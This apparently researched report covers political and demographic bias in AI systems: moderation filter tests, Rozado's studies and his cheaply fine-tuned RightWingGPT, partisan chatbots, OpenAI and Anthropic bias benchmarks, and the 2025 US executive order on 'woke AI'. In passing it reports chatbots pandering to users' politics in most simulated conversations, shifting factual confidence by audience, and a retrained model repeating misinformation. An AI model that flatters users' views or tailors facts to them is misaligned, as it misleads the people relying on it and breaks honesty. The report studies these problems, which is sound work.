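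They ran the sentences through seven systems. Two were dedicated moderation filters, from OpenAI and the French company Mistral, and one was Google's Perspective API, an older tool for detecting toxic comments. The other four were general language models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3, which they asked to rate each sentence for hate speech.

The systems scored identical sentences very differently. The hateful sentences averaged 0.943 on Mistral's filter and 0.514 on Perspective. OpenAI's average was in between, but its scores varied more than any other system's, with a standard deviation of 0.369. Fasching and Lelkes read this as less consistent decision-making. That seems a little unfair, since the sentences ranged from complaints that a group was "too sensitive" to calls for its extermination, and a good filter should score those differently.

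Averaged over all seven systems, hateful sentences about sexual orientation scored 0.822, those about race 0.786 and those about gender 0.769. Sentences about class scored 0.576, and those about education and ideology each scored 0.557. Rozado found broadly the same order in OpenAI's filter, while these averages cover systems from several companies. The comparison is rough because the categories also include slurs, which raise the averages for race and sexual orientation.

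Some results for OpenAI's filter do not fit a simple left-wing bias. It gave hateful sentences about Christians an average score of 0.814, well above those from Claude 3.5 Sonnet (0.642) and GPT-4o (0.588). It gave the same sentences about "woke people" an average of 0.417, the lowest of the seven systems. Both results fit OpenAI's definition, which protects religion but not ideology. Fasching and Lelkes also tested men, women, Democrats, Republicans, liberals and conservatives, but they do not discuss those groups separately. It is therefore unclear whether the gaps Rozado found remain in the newer filter.

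In the study, OpenAI's filter appeared to flag any sentence that scored above 0.40, whichever group it was about. Fasching and Lelkes point out that flags can be biased even with the same threshold for every group, because bias can enter earlier, when the filter assigns the score.

The newer filter seems to depend less on group names alone. It gave positive sentences about members of the Ku Klux Klan an average score of 0.03, while Mistral's filter gave them more than 0.99. It also gave low scores, between 0.018 and 0.142, to positive sentences that contained anti-Black slurs, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave them at least 0.855. Which scores are better depends on whether a slur is hateful in every context.

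Like Rozado, Fasching and Lelkes did not measure how hateful each sentence seemed to people, so they could show that the systems disagree but not which was right. They are now comparing the systems' scores with human judgements, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech*.

### Choosing between two people

In his 2026 report, also for the Manhattan Institute, Rozado studied decisions rather than insults. He had 20 language models choose between two people in 24 situations. In 12, the person chosen would benefit, for example by getting a promotion, a mortgage or an organ transplant. In the other 12, the person chosen would be harmed, for example by a layoff, an eviction or an arrest.

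Language models wrote the application letters, medical notes and other documents for the test. Rozado labelled one document in each pair with a man's name and gender and the other with a woman's. Each model judged each pair twice, with the labels swapped the second time, so that differences between the documents could not favour either sex overall.

When the outcome was good, the models chose the woman in 56.4% of 23,983 decisions. The preference was statistically significant in most of the models and in every situation except the two medical ones. The woman's share fell to 54.1% when Rozado removed the gender field but left the names. When the outcome was bad, the models chose the man 51.3% of the time. The difference was significant only in a relationship dispute, where they blamed the man more often. It was not significant in the other situations, including a choice of which social media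 post to remove.

Ethnicity had an even smaller effect. The models chose white candidates slightly less often for good outcomes, but the difference disappeared when Rozado removed the ethnicity field. Document order had a larger effect than either trait in the good-outcome gender tests, where the models chose the first candidate 57.2% of the time. The Manhattan Institute's press release, *New Report* (2026), fairly calls the effects "measurable, albeit modest". Rozado acknowledges that real applications might produce different results because men and women may describe themselves differently.

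Rozado recommends hiding names, gender and ethnicity from a model that has to choose between people, then checking the results for each group. Hiding the group would not work for a moderation filter, because whether an insult counts as hate under OpenAI's definition depends on the group it is aimed at. Without that information, the filter could not distinguish an insult about women from one about chess players.

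## The model retrained to lean right, and the report's recommendations

After testing OpenAI's unmodified software in his first two experiments, Rozado retrained a model in the third to find out how much work it would take to give it political leanings opposite to ChatGPT's.

Rozado first chose the political views that RightWingGPT would express. It was to favour the traditional family, Christian values, low taxes, light regulation and patriotism. It was also to support bigger defence budgets and independence from the UN Security Council, and to accept some loss of civil liberties in return for protection from crime and terrorism. Rozado wanted these views to be "roughly a mirror image" of ChatGPT's, according to the newsletter passage in Marginal Revolution. The quizzes had placed ChatGPT on the libertarian left, so its mirror image was the authoritarian right, and a small-government libertarian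 would reject many of RightWingGPT's views.

Rozado next curated the training examples by hand: 354 right-leaning answers to quiz questions and 224 longer answers to other questions with political connotations. He drew partly on conservative thinkers such as Thomas Sowell, Milton Friedman and Roger Scruton. He then had another OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, reword the questions to enlarge the training set without writing more answers. Finally, he used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train Davinci, a close relative of ChatGPT, on the enlarged set. The computing for all the trial runs, training and testing cost less than $300, not counting his own time.

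Accounts of the details differ. A forum post, *The Crazy Years*, quotes a version of Rozado's newsletter that gives 489 long answers instead of 224. In that version, the quiz answers came from 11 tests, the rewording covered answers as well as questions, and the finished set held 5,282 pairs of prompts and replies. The New York Times, in the story excerpted by Slashdot, wrote of "about 5,000 data points", probably because it counted the examples after the rewording, while the brief counted them before. The gap between 224 and 489 remains unexplained. The newsletter also places Davinci in the GPT-3 family, while the brief places it in GPT-3.5. These differences don't change the main result, because on either count Rozado needed fewer than 900 answers before the rewording.

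### How far the retraining worked

Rozado tested RightWingGPT on quizzes that he had not used in training, and it consistently chose right-of-centre answers. This result is less impressive because political quizzes tend to ask about the same issues, so the 354 quiz answers used in training had already prepared the model for the new quizzes. He also let some people he chose try the model, and they all agreed that it leaned right, but he does not say how many there were.

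The Times reporters' account is more useful because they could ask what they liked. RightWingGPT praised free-market capitalism and played down the consequences of climate change. It was much less likely than ChatGPT to acknowledge systemic racism. When the reporters pressed it on sensitive subjects or right-wing conspiracy theories, it repeated misinformation. Rozado had set out to change the model's opinions, but judging by these answers, he may also have made it less accurate. To confirm that, someone would have had to ask Davinci the same questions before the retraining.

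The experiment shows that a model's politics could be steered cheaply, but not that OpenAI had steered ChatGPT on purpose. If anything, it makes it more plausible that any bias was accidental.

Rozado later repeated the exercise with GPT-3.5 Turbo. *How Chatbots became Political* describes how he spent a total of about $2,000 training a left-wing model on partisan sources such as The New Yorker and a right-wing model on ones such as National Review. Companies have since tried to give real products a political lean, with mixed results. Brookings tested Arya, a chatbot from the conservative social network Gab, and it scored at the far right end of the Pew quiz. But Arya answered 42.5% of the questions inconsistently when the researchers repeated them, and it sometimes garbled "Strongly agree" into "agreeStrongly". Truth Search, from Donald Trump's Truth Social, cited conservative outlets but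 still scored as left-leaning.

Elon Musk has had similar trouble with Grok. In *The Chatbot Culture Wars Are Here*, a July 2025 New York Times article, Roose describes it veering between antisemitic outbursts and conventionally liberal answers. He quotes Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, who calls control over a chatbot's many subtle answers "a leading-edge technical problem". Pushing a model to the right is evidently much easier than getting it to hold a chosen position on every subject. Neutrality is also a chosen position, so the low price of RightWingGPT is a poor guide to what a reliably neutral chatbot would cost.

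### The six conclusions

The brief ends with six numbered points, which mix predictions with advice:

1. Political and demographic biases in widely used AI systems can degrade democratic institutions.
2. Public AI systems with a clear political bias can increase polarization.
3. AI systems should largely remain neutral on most normative questions, which ask what ought to be and which evidence alone cannot settle.
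4. They should offer facts where evidence can decide a matter, and balanced, diverse sources where it cannot.
5. Society should consider whether AI systems are ever justified in discriminating between demographic groups.
6. Researchers need to find the sources of the biases. AI systems should be transparent about their inner workings, and outside institutions could publish report cards that score them for bias.

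The first point depends on Rozado's forecast that chatbots would replace Google search and that people would rely on them for everyday decisions. This would give the systems great power to shape what people believe and do.

### Partisan chatbots and polarization

Rozado's second point is that a chatbot with obvious politics attracts people who enjoy having their opinions confirmed and drives away people who disagree. Many of those who leave find a chatbot closer to their own views, which someone can now build for a few hundred dollars. Each side then gets its information from a chatbot that reinforces what it already believes. Some people hoped that chatbots with built-in political views might help opposing camps find common ground, but Knight (2023), in the Wired newsletter *The Politics of Language Models*, worried that this would fail if the chatbots became weapons in the culture wars.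 Musk had just announced a rival to ChatGPT called "TruthGPT".

Partisan chatbots now exist, as Rozado predicted. Brookings notes that people tend to prefer models that share their beliefs. That supports the first step of the argument, but it doesn't show that millions of people are changing chatbots for political reasons.

Chatbots can also influence opinions through personalized conversation, according to research cited by Brookings. But a partisan chatbot would mostly agree with the people who chose it, and might harden their views without converting anyone.

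Other recent work suggests that people may not need to change chatbots to get answers that fit their politics. *AI Pandering* reports an experiment in which language models played users with different politics and talked to ChatGPT and Grok about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety. The simulated users never stated their ideology, but the chatbots still moved towards endorsing the user's initial view in 60–90% of conversations. They also recommended different news sources to liberals and conservatives, and expressed different levels of confidence in the same factual claims. Some replies encouraged real-world action in line with the user's views.

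Ordinary users probably see less of this. The effect was strongest for extreme and confrontational characters. In the Algorithms+Elections Project's study, real people asked election questions from their own accounts, and ChatGPT's memory of them shifted its answers only slightly. Still, the finding complicates Rozado's remedy. A chatbot could give balanced answers to a neutral tester yet agree with each committed partisan, leaving conservatives and liberals in separate bubbles inside the same product.

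### The neutrality rule

Rozado's rule depends on separating factual questions, such as whether vaccines cause autism, from normative ones, such as whether abortion is desirable. He also counts immigration quotas, gender roles and constitutional monarchy as normative.

Many political questions involve both facts and values. The minimum wage, which ChatGPT favoured in the quizzes, is an example. Economists can study whether a particular increase would eliminate jobs, and whose, but they cannot settle by measurement whether higher pay for many workers justifies lost jobs for a few, or whether the state should stop an employer and a worker from agreeing on a lower wage. A chatbot that followed the rule would describe the research, explain the competing values, and decline to say whether the minimum should rise. It would still have to decide how much weight to give conflicting studies, so a reader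 could accept every fact in its summary and reasonably find the summary slanted.

People also disagree about which questions are factual. Rozado lists ChatGPT's claim that white people benefit from privilege as a political answer. A sociologist who measures discrimination in hiring might call at least part of that claim an empirical finding.

Rozado wants neutrality where there is "a variety of legitimate human opinions". A deeper objection is that someone has to decide which opinions are legitimate. In Curmudgucation's *Can They Fix Chatbot Bias?*, the retired teacher Peter Greene asks who will make such decisions, and says he does not need both sides of flat-earth theory or Holocaust denial. Rozado's rule covers both examples, because it lets a chatbot say that false claims are false. A harder case is the view that slavery should return. Evidence cannot refute a value in the way it refutes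 a claim about vaccines, yet hardly anyone would want a chatbot to present slavery as one side of an open debate. Excluding that view is a moral and political judgment, even if an easy one, and such judgments get harder for views closer to the mainstream. Brookings cites Stanford researchers who go further and argue that even a moderate position is a political perspective.

The best reply is that a chatbot can be more or less fair without being perfectly neutral, and that people on each side can help to judge it. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) sets a helpful standard, the "Ideological Turing Test", which requires the chatbot to describe each side's views in terms that side would recognise and support. On abortion or the minimum wage, this leaves much less for the developer to decide, since both camps are large and can say whether a summary is fair to them. The test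 does not determine which camps the chatbot should represent. Developers will have to decide that themselves, and the most they can do is publish their decision so that others can object.

### Developers' own tests

OpenAI now says that ChatGPT "shouldn't have political bias in any direction". Its *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test for measuring progress, with about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions of a question, ranging from angry liberal through neutral to angry conservative. On immigration, one version includes the phrase "racist border militarization" and another opens with the claim that the country is being invaded.

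GPT-5 then grades the replies for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political stance
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more than another
- refusing to discuss politics without a good reason

The third and fourth are close to what Rozado complained about in 2023. The overall score runs from 0 to 1, and lower is better. Among the older models, the worst scores were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Strongly worded liberal questions pulled the models away from objectivity more than strongly worded conservative ones did.

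OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. This number is nearly useless for judging how the chatbot handles politics, because it covers all responses, including recipes and computer code. OpenAI attributes the low figure partly to how rarely people ask politically slanted questions. The share of biased replies in political conversations would be far more informative, but OpenAI does not give it.

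Greene objects that loading a question changes what it asks, so the answer should change too. The objection is fair for some of the examples, although OpenAI's grader checks each reply for faults and does not require all five replies to match. Outsiders cannot check the result, which is a bigger weakness. Brookings complains that OpenAI provides no way to reproduce the test and little detail about how it wrote the questions.

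Anthropic's test, published a month later, is easier to check because the company released its questions and grading instructions. It gives a model paired requests from opposing political sides, such as essays defending each party's health policy, and compares the depth and quality of the replies. On 1,350 pairs covering 150 topics, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%.

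Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers, including its own. Anthropic tried other graders on a sample, and GPT-5 agreed with Claude's verdicts on even-handedness 92% of the time. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the two graders differed most over Llama 4, partly because GPT-5 sometimes accepted a polite reply that had not done what the user asked. The comparison between companies is also uneven because Claude had its usual background instructions, which tell it to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini had none. The lack of instructions may have lowered GPT-5's score by a few points, but it plainly did not lower Gemini's.

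A model can score high on Anthropic's measure and still lean left, because it can write equally good essays for both parties but favour one when it has to choose in a survey. Törnberg and Schimmel found that both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 answered opinion surveys more like Democrats than Republicans. Anthropic's measure matters more for someone who wants help with an essay, while the survey answers may be the better guide for someone who asks the chatbot what to think.

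Independent report cards, which Rozado recommended, have been slower to appear. Brookings scored seven chatbots in late 2025 and said it knew of no shared industry benchmark for political bias. It borrowed the wording of its prompts from Rozado's 2024 study, so his later research influenced at least one outside scorecard. His own 2025 ranking of 20 models for the Manhattan Institute comes closest to what the brief proposed. Neither OpenAI's post nor Anthropic's mentions the brief, and both companies had a more pressing reason to publish. Fortune (2025) linked Anthropic's announcement to the Trump administration's campaign against "woke AI". Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) noted that companies had been unsure how to comply with the president's order on the subject.

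### The 2025 executive order

Trump signed that order on 23 July 2025. The White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", it must not manipulate its responses in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

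The two principles resemble Rozado's division between facts and values, but the order does not cite him or the brief. Its examples come from later incidents, such as an image generator that changed the race of the Founding Fathers. The order is also less even-handed than his proposal. It names only one ideology, DEI, and counts "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among DEI's concepts, so its definition of neutrality includes one side's answer to a disputed question.

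However, the order requires less of developers than its title suggests. It forbids them to encode partisan judgments "intentionally", so a lean that a model picked up by accident from its training text would not obviously break that rule. It also allows such judgments if users can readily see them, and lets companies comply by disclosing documents such as a model's background instructions.

Roose reports two main criticisms. Genevieve Lakier, a law professor at the University of Chicago, said that withholding contracts over a chatbot's outputs looked like unconstitutional pressure on speech. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology called the standard "really vague" and impossible to meet.

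The White House budget office turned the order into purchasing rules in December 2025. Its memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), repeats both principles but leaves out the words "such as DEI". It gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their policies. Agencies must ask every vendor for basic documents and a way for users to report biased outputs, and they may also ask for the results of the vendor's own bias tests. In Lawfare, Hickok (2026) criticised the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The memo falls short of the outside monitoring that Rozado had recommended.

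The order remains in force, though agencies are applying it differently. The General Services Administration, a central purchasing agency, softened its standard contract clause in the autumn of 2026. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reported in August that technology companies had objected to the draft's "unbiased AI principles", among other things. The final clause mostly drops that phrase and the ban on partisan judgments, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). Contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" to build models that answer factually. The government keeps the right to test models for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and can suspend their use at any time.

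The Pentagon has kept closer to the original wording. Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that on 20 October 2026 the Pentagon sent its purchasing officials contract templates based on the two principles and told them that compliance was mandatory. Officials may adapt the language to the risk of each purchase. The budget office's memo expires in December 2027 unless its director extends it.
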